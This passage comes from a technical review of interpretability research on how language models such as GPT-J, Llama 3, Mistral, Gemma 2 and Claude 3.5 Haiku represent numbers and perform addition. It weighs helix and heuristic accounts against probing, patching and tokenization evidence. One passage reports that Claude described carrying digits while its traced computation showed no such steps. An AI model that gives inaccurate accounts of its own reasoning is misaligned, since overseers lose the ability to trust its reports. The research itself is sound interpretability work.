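The labels that Nikankin and colleagues use don't distinguish a rule from a wave either. A neuron might be active on the positive half of a wave with period 10 and promote answers according to the same wave. If the wave peaks at 2, the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly are exactly the sums that end in 2, so the matching procedure would label it as a last-digit heuristic with a perfect score. They label one neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B as a heuristic for results with a 6 in the tens place. The ten numbers it promotes most all end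 in 63 or 64, including 164, 363 and 963, so it could just as well have a period of 100.

### Calculating the answer and writing it out

The two groups also focused on different stages of the calculation. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J builds the helix for the answer in layers 14 to 18 and converts it into logits from layer 19 on. Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics in GPT-J only from layer 17 on, so most of the layers they studied fall in the second stage.

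The same is probably true of Llama. Feucht and colleagues found that the sum appears after the MLP in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama 3 8B works the same way, 2,600 of its 3,200 important neurons for addition are in layers after the calculation. Many of the heuristics could then be steps in turning an already computed sum into an output token.

A rule such as "if the result ends in 2, promote numbers ending in 2" requires the model to have some information about the last digit of the result. A neuron can estimate the size of a sum by adding the sizes of the two numbers, but it can't easily get the last digit this way, because last digits wrap around at 10. Earlier layers probably have to combine the last digits first. The heuristic describes what happens next and leaves open whether the model combined them by rotation, with a lookup table or in some other way.

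The labels fit this division into stages. Of the four randomly chosen addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues present, the two in layer 31 respond to the result, and the two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the numbers in the prompt. Naganna and colleagues report larger counts for the neurons that Llama 3 8B shares between symbols, words and code. These neurons have 596 labels for remainders of the result when the sums are in symbols, but only 22 to 40 labels, across the three formats, for remainders of both numbers in the prompt.

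*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect the two accounts through a layer-by-layer description of how Llama 3 8B adds multi-digit numbers.

### Objections and replies

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but call them "only a partial view", because models also use many other features, as well as heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. They were responding to Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL, and they also pointed out that this model had been fine-tuned on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark later answered the second objection by finding the helix in models without such fine-tuning. The first objection still applies, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's detailed evidence is for addition, and on several other tasks the helix explained less than a PCA baseline of the same size.

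Nikankin and colleagues also treat Llama's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't run a true algorithm. This is less convincing, since a model can follow a general method imprecisely. The two explanations of the errors are also more similar than they sound, because the fault is in the step that produces the logits whether the model decodes the helix incorrectly or its heuristic neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

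A bag of heuristics can explain the typical error of 10 as well as the helix can. When the answer is 82, both 72 and 92 satisfy all the rules about the last digit, so the model can output one of them if the rules about size are too weak. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, cites work by Štefánik and colleagues that could predict arithmetic accuracy from how closely the representation of the answer follows sine waves. This favours the helix as an explanation of errors, but a bag of heuristics that takes its input from those waves would also do worse when the waves are distorted.

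Kantamneni and Tegmark criticize research on circuits more generally, arguing that a full explanation has to cover both how a model represents a number and how later parts of the model use that representation. The bag of heuristics is weaker on representation. It describes when each neuron fires and what it promotes, but gives less detail about the format in which the neurons receive numbers.

Both papers also qualify their claims. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are patterns people easily recognise and may not be the ones the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons in the heuristics study have activation patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J. Partly for this reason, they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

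The helix paper's own results for GPT-J also don't fully fit a pure rotation. The paper examines the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits. A neuron that responds to the sum with a given period often promotes answers with the same period, as the helix account predicts. But the patterns of promoted answers are too complex for simple sine waves to describe well, so the model may also use more specific rules.

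### Lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and the results contain elements of both accounts. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the study's method, which replaces a model's MLPs with a component trained to imitate them. The component's "features" play the role of neurons but are usually easier to interpret. The researchers trace which features contributed to an answer. To see what a feature responds to, they plot its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

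For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates another feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths single out 95.

The researchers compare the feature for 6 and 9 to an entry in a lookup table, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits. When they asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace for the same question contained only the same kinds of features as before, and none of these steps.

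The lookup feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts an end time of minute 45 for a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

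These lookup features are good evidence that the model uses rules of thumb, since each covers one combination of last digits or approximate sizes. But they are more than an unordered collection, because the features work in sequence and suppressing a lookup feature affects the answer mostly through later features. The model also uses the same lookup feature in very different contexts, as one would expect of a general method of addition. The division between size and last digit resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found between long and short periods in GPT-2-XL.

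The study is weak evidence against circular representations of numbers. The replacement component represents each input with a small number of active features, so it could split one circle of period 10 into ten separate features, one per digit. A lookup table with all 100 pairs of last digits would also give the same answers as rotation on that circle, so the features may describe a rotation in pieces.

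There is no public information on how Claude 3.5 Haiku splits numbers into tokens, which limits comparison with the other models. The last-digit path contributes to the answer at the "=" sign, before the model has written anything. A model that wrote the 9 first wouldn't have to compute the 5 yet, so Claude 3.5 Haiku probably writes 95 as one token. If so, the study doesn't show how a model that writes each digit as a separate token would add.

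### Evidence from the same neurons

No published study appears to have described the same neurons both as heuristics and as parts of a helix and compared the two descriptions. Feucht and colleagues come closest, because the 28 neurons they found in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are where the model combines the two numbers. Their results are relevant to several of the remaining differences between the accounts.

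The Clock algorithm uses one operation for all numbers, while a bag of heuristics can use different rules for different cases. The evidence for a single operation is mixed. By the same selection criterion, 26 neurons matter for questions about hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of them are among the 28 that matter for ordinary addition. This suggests one shared mechanism. But one of the two neurons with period 2 fires only when both numbers are even, although the sum is also even when both are odd. Rotation on a circle of period 2 would treat these two cases alike, so this neuron looks more like a heuristic.

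The accounts also differ on whether neurons act independently, as they would in a bag of heuristics. In Llama, neurons with the same period give the correct position on their circle only when their outputs are combined. Neurons with different periods write to circles at right angles to one another, so they interfere very little. This pattern supports the helix account for this step.

Small networks trained only on modular addition show the same pattern more clearly. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron in such a network ends up with a single active frequency, whereas a sharp last-digit rule would need five. The neurons in Llama also form groups by period, but this doesn't show what shape their responses take, because a neuron that fires only for sums ending in 2 also has a period of 10.

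When Llama got a question about months wrong, Feucht and colleagues copied the directions representing the sum into an ordinary addition prompt, and the correct sum appeared in 63% of these cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had computed 30 but failed to convert it to the right month. Many of these mistakes therefore happen after the addition, though ordinary sums don't require converting the result to a month.

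Sums outside the training data would be a better test, because rotation should work for any two numbers on the helix, while a rule works only for the cases it covers. Nobody has cleanly tested this in a large model, because it is hard to know which sums the training text contained. GPT-J is much less accurate with numbers up to 300 than with numbers up to 99, but this isn't clear evidence against rotation. The lower accuracy comes from prompts without an instruction, and Kantamneni and Tegmark got significantly better results with one. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region, so the helix may not extend to them.

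For Llama 3, each account currently explains a different part of the behaviour. The 28 neurons produce most of what layer 18 contributes to addition, and their periods and directions fit a helix much better than they fit a collection of unrelated rules. But when only these neurons are active in that layer, the model makes extra mistakes, mostly when adding two large numbers, possibly because Feucht and colleagues missed neurons with longer periods. The heuristics cover more of the model, including the later layers and the other three operations, but explain less about how it obtains the sum.

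Existing methods could compare the two accounts directly. Researchers could replace the values of Llama's important neurons with fitted waves, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did in GPT-J, then with rules that have the same number of adjustable parameters, and see which replacement keeps more answers correct. They could also patch in a point halfway between 7 and 8 on the circle of period 10. If the model computes by rotation, the answer's position should move by half a step, whereas sharp rules for each digit should make it jump from one position to the next.

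## Whether the same representation appears when digits are split one by one

The evidence for a shared helix comes from models that read each tested number as a single token. Gemma 2 and Mistral split numbers into digits, so they have to combine 3, 4 and 7 to represent 347. The usual methods for finding periodic features can give positive results in such a model even if it never represents the number as a whole.

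### What ten number tokens can show

A Fourier transform of Gemma 2's ten digit embeddings can only show periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Any difference between the embeddings has to appear at one or more of these periods, so power at 2, 5 and 10 is almost guaranteed.

Even a clear peak at period 10 wouldn't show that the digits form a circle. If the ten embeddings were on a straight line in order of size, the power at period 10 would still be more than ten times the power at period 2. The transform treats 0 as the number after 9, so the line becomes a steady rise followed by a sudden drop, which resembles one slow wave.

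Remainder probes for 2, 5 and 10 are also easy to pass, since they need only the last token. A probe for $n$ mod 100 needs just one more digit, the 4 in the tens place, which attention must have copied to the last position. The probe can then score each of the 100 remainders by adding one score for the tens digit and another for the last digit, so it can succeed even if the model stores the two digits separately and never combines them.

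The last digit of $n$ doesn't determine $n$ mod 7. For example, 7, 17 and 27 leave remainders of 0, 3 and 6. If a probe could read $n$ mod 7 at the last digit's token, the model would probably have combined the digits. However, the helix has no circle of period 7, so a failed probe wouldn't be evidence against a helix.

### Separate digits can look like a helix

Whether a digit-splitting model represents whole numbers with a period of 100 is hard to test, because the tens digit also repeats every 100 numbers. Suppose that a model places only the tens digit on a circle, with 36° between neighbouring digits:

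| Number | Circle of period 100 | Circle for the tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 45 | 162° | 144° |
| 49 | 176.4° | 144° |
| 50 | 180° | 180° |

The position on the first circle changes smoothly, while the position on the second jumps once every ten numbers. The two look almost the same in a Fourier transform, because a single wave of period 100 accounts for about 97% of the variation in the second.

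For numbers up to 99, the rest of the helix can't show whether a model represents the whole number or each digit separately. Its line is ten times the tens digit plus the last digit, and its circles of period 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit. A model that represents the two digits separately could therefore have something very close to a helix.

The difference affects how the model adds. For 37 + 45, the smooth circle gives the position of 82 directly. The circle for the tens digit gives 108° + 144° = 252°, which is the position of a 7. The model would still have to add the carry from 7 + 5, as in column addition.

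Numbers just below a multiple of ten can distinguish a smooth circle from a stepped one. On the smooth circle, 49 is much closer to 50 than to 40, but on the stepped circle 49 and 40 are at the same point. In GPT-J, the numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of their fit were roughly where expected, which suggests a smooth circle. The same test would work at the last digit of a number in Gemma 2.

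Llama may also represent digits more separately than the helix account implies. Feucht and colleagues found that the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have periods of 20, 50 and 100 as well as 2, 5 and 10. We would expect this if the tens digit had the same set of circles as the last digit. For example, whether the tens digit is odd or even follows a pattern that repeats every 20 numbers. This is only a hint, because a smooth helix could have these periods too, but it fits with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B has separate groups of neurons for each digit place.

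### Digit circles in Llama 3 and Mistral

The most direct comparison between a model with whole-number tokens and one that splits digits comes from Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and took the vector at each number's last token. For each digit place $i$, they then fitted a matrix $P_i$ with two rows, so that

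$$P_i h \approx \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{10}\right)$$

where $h$ is the vector and $x_i$ is the digit. The angle of the resulting point gives the probe's guess. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this in other bases, such as base 8, in which 347 is written as 533.

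In base 10, the probes got 91% of the numbers right in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In Mistral's best layer, they got all 200 right. Accuracy in other bases was mostly below 20%, though it was relatively high in base 5. Probes that represented the number's whole value on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time.

Mistral reads 347 as three separate digits, so the vector at the 7 also contains the 3 and the 4. Llama splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so it has to combine tokens too. About half of the numbers in the experiment have four digits, and if the probes had failed on all of these, accuracy could not have been much above 50%. Both models therefore combine a number's digits at its last token.

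The probes are much weaker evidence that the digits lie on circles. If Mistral represented the ten possible tens digits with ten unrelated directions, a matrix could still map them to points in order around a circle. Probes for most other bases would also do badly on any representation based on decimal digits. Levy and Geva found that linear probes were less accurate than circular ones, but this could be because a circle, for its size, leaves more room between neighbouring digits than a line does. A circular probe therefore tolerates more noise however the model arranges the digits.

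They have better evidence for circles in Llama, from a PCA of its single-token numbers, which doesn't use the digits' values. In layer 2, the numbers from 0 to 99 form one half circle and the larger numbers form another. The half circles aren't conclusive evidence, because PCA often bends an ordered sequence into an arch. In layer 5, they average the vectors of all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages also form a circular pattern. They don't report a PCA for Mistral.

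Llama seems to use the same format for number words. Probes trained only on numerals correctly decoded 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" in layer 14, the best layer. The tokens in "twenty-two" contain no digits, so the model must have learned that the word and the numeral 22 are related. This is evidence that the format doesn't depend on one way of splitting the input.

### Changing one digit

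To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed one digit in layer 3 by reversing the vector's components along the two directions of that digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
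| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers in which the changed digit is off by one. Choosing a number at random would give the intended one 0.1% of the time, and moving the vector along a linear direction for number size gave it less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but most attempts didn't give the exact result. Levy and Geva also had to make the reversed components 19 times larger, which was as far as they could go before the model wrote something other than a number. They suggest that Llama may have other representations of the same number, or that some information has already moved to later positions by layer 3.

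The experiment tests only whether Llama can repeat a number, since adding 0 doesn't require any calculation. All the numbers in the experiment are also single tokens. Mistral wasn't tested this way, so it isn't known whether Mistral uses the digits that the probes can read.

Levy and Geva also found that when Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 15 numbers. In another test, Llama chose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when that digit was the units, 97% when it was the tens and 92% when it was the hundreds. A model that compared numbers only by size should be much more accurate at comparing 121 with 221 than 121 with 122.

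These errors are evidence against a model that represents only size, but a helix can also produce errors of 10. Llama 3 and GPT-4o both group digits, so their errors can't show what happens in a model that splits numbers into single digits.

### Gaps at 10 and 100

Cacioli tested more models that split digits, but measured distances between numbers instead of looking for circles. He placed each number in four sentences, such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", and averaged its vectors. He then compared two predictions of how far apart the numbers should be. One used only the difference between their logarithms, and the other added a fixed distance if one number had more digits.

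The second prediction fitted better in every middle layer of all six models. The table shows how much it raised the rank correlation with the measured distances, for numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130:

| Model | Token count changes at 10 and 100 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.035 | 0.162 |
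| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Yes | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yes | 0.087 | 0.476 |

Llama has gaps at both 10 and 100 even though its token count doesn't change at either. Cacioli writes in one place that the count changes at 100 for every model, but this isn't true of Llama 3. The gains at 10 are smallest in the two Llama models, which could mean that an extra token widens the gap, but the gains at 100 are larger in Llama than in Qwen, Mistral or Gemma.

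A break at 100 also appears in Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for GPT-J, where these numbers are single tokens too, and in the half circles Levy and Geva found in Llama. A similar break in Gemma might therefore not be caused by splitting digits. If Gemma has such a break, researchers looking for a helix there should fit two-digit and three-digit numbers separately.

Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough to produce the gap. But Llama's input doesn't include the characters inside a token, so it must have learned in training that 99 and 100 differ in this way. It may have learned this from the contexts in which people use longer and shorter numbers, which would fit the text-statistics view.

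Cacioli found no comparable gap at the control points, 15 and 150. It is still unclear how much of the gap at 10 comes from the number of digits and how much from a new first digit. Testing 19 and 20, where the first digit changes but the number of digits doesn't, would help separate the two.

A clear gap also doesn't mean that the model uses it. In Llama, Cacioli moved vectors along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, then asked the model which of two numbers was larger. This changed the difference between the two answers' logits by 0.621 in layer 5, but by only 0.018 in layer 16, where the geometric pattern was stronger. A helix in Gemma's later layers could also have little effect on its answers, so a researcher who found one would still need to test its effect by patching.

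### Numbers that take two or three tokens

Fu and colleagues extended their remainder probes to numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens when they are too long for one. They took the vector at the last token in a middle layer. None of the seven models splits every digit, but the results show whether models combine several tokens into one representation. The table gives kappa in percent:

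| Model | Single tokens from 0 to 999 | Mod 10 | Mod 100 | Mod 1000 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 819 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 877 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
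| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |

Fu and colleagues describe this as a harder test than probing single tokens, because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. But for most of these remainders, the probe doesn't need the whole number. In Llama, the last token of 347618 is 618, which is already the remainder after division by 1000.

How much the last token reveals about $n$ depends on how many digits $n$ has. Llama splits 12345 into 123 and 45, so the last token gives $n$ mod 100 but not $n$ mod 1000. It splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so the last token gives only $n$ mod 10. Fu and colleagues don't say how they chose the numbers. If they sampled evenly from the whole range, 90% of the numbers would have six digits, and a probe that used only the last token could get $n$ mod 1000 right about 90% of the time. The Llama models score between 88% and 92%, so these results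 don't show that the models combine tokens.

The results for GPT-2 are more informative. Its tokenizer splits numbers in irregular places, so the last token of 2251, for example, is just 1. To score 98% on $n$ mod 1000, the probe must sometimes use digits from earlier tokens, unless the sample contained very few numbers split this way. The three models with the most gaps in their number vocabularies also have the highest scores on this remainder, possibly because a model with irregular splits more often has to work out which digit belongs in which place.

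No model does meaningfully better than chance on $n$ mod 7. This result is consistent with both a model that collects the digits without combining them and one that combines them on a helix with the usual periods. Fu and colleagues say that remainders after division by 10,000 are also readable, but they give no figures. This would be a better test for Llama because it requires at least one digit from an earlier token.

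### Evidence on Gemma and Qwen

Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test their expectation that Gemma 2 needs extra steps to combine its digits. No published study appears to have fitted a helix to multi-digit numbers in Gemma, Qwen or Mistral and patched the fit into the model during addition.

The curve of years that Karkada and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B is some evidence that Gemma represents more than a number's last digit. To place 1735 and 1935 at different points on that curve, the model needs information about the century at the last digit. But years are a special case, because a model learns many facts about individual years and can represent when a year was without using it in a sum.

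A model could also represent each number in the prompt as a helix without representing the answer as one. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B has no group of neurons for the units digit when it starts writing a three-digit answer. The model might combine 3, 4 and 7 into a helix for 347, then use that helix only to work out the first digit of the sum. Researchers would need to look for helices separately at the numbers in the prompt and at each position where the model writes a digit.

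Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into a small number of active features, could help with the search. So could attribution graphs, which Anthropic used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing its MLPs with transcoders. No published study appears to have used these methods to test the helix in Gemma, Qwen or Mistral either.

Results from Llama suggest that these tools could find the right parts of Gemma without showing whether those parts form circles. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off 87 transcoder features lowers accuracy to 30.6%, nearly as far as switching off the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found. The transcoder therefore finds much the same mechanism but divides it into about three times as many pieces. In Gemma, a separate feature for each digit could be either a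 piece of a circle or an entry in a lookup table.

### Splitting the same number in different ways

Researchers can avoid the other differences between Gemma and Llama by giving one model the same number in different pieces.

In an early experiment, Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which normally group digits from the left. They added commas so that the digits were grouped from the right, and the models did better at addition.

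This shows that the way a number is split can affect accuracy even when the model's weights stay the same. It doesn't show how the model represented the number in either case. Misaligned groups make addition harder whether a model uses rotation or rules of thumb, since both methods depend on pairing the right digits. The commas also add tokens and make the numbers look different, so the direction of grouping isn't the only change.

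Models differ in how well they cope with unfamiliar splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports tests in which three instruction-tuned models read text that had been cut up at random or into single characters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, their scores changed as follows:

| Model | Usual tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | −3.7 | −7.3 |
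| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | −11.6 | −24.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5 | −16.3 | −29.1 |

These questions consist mostly of words, so the scores are weak evidence about how the models handle numbers. Qwen's tokenizer already splits numbers into single digits, so splitting 347 into characters doesn't change its input. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have tokens for three-digit numbers, so splitting 347 into 3, 4 and 7 gives them an unusual input.

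Accuracy also can't show whether a model represents the two versions in the same way. Llama might answer correctly by adding the digits column by column, without forming the representation it has for the single token 347. It might also form that representation but answer incorrectly because the unfamiliar tokens disrupt a later step.

A researcher could test this by giving Llama 3.1 the prompt "347 + 231 =" twice, once with whole-number tokens and once with single digits. After fitting a helix to the whole-number version, they could check whether the vector at the final digit of 347, the 7, moves towards the same point in later layers. Patching that vector into the whole-number prompt would test whether the model can use it for addition. Llama would still write 578 as one token, so only the tokenization of the input would differ.

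Two findings give reason to expect at least a partial match. The digit probes that Levy and Geva trained on numerals also work on number words, and Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B uses many of the same late-layer neurons for sums written in symbols, words and code. But a match would show only that a model trained on whole-number tokens can convert digits into a format it already has. Gemma had to develop its format from digits alone, and researchers can't run the experiment in reverse because Gemma has no token for 347.
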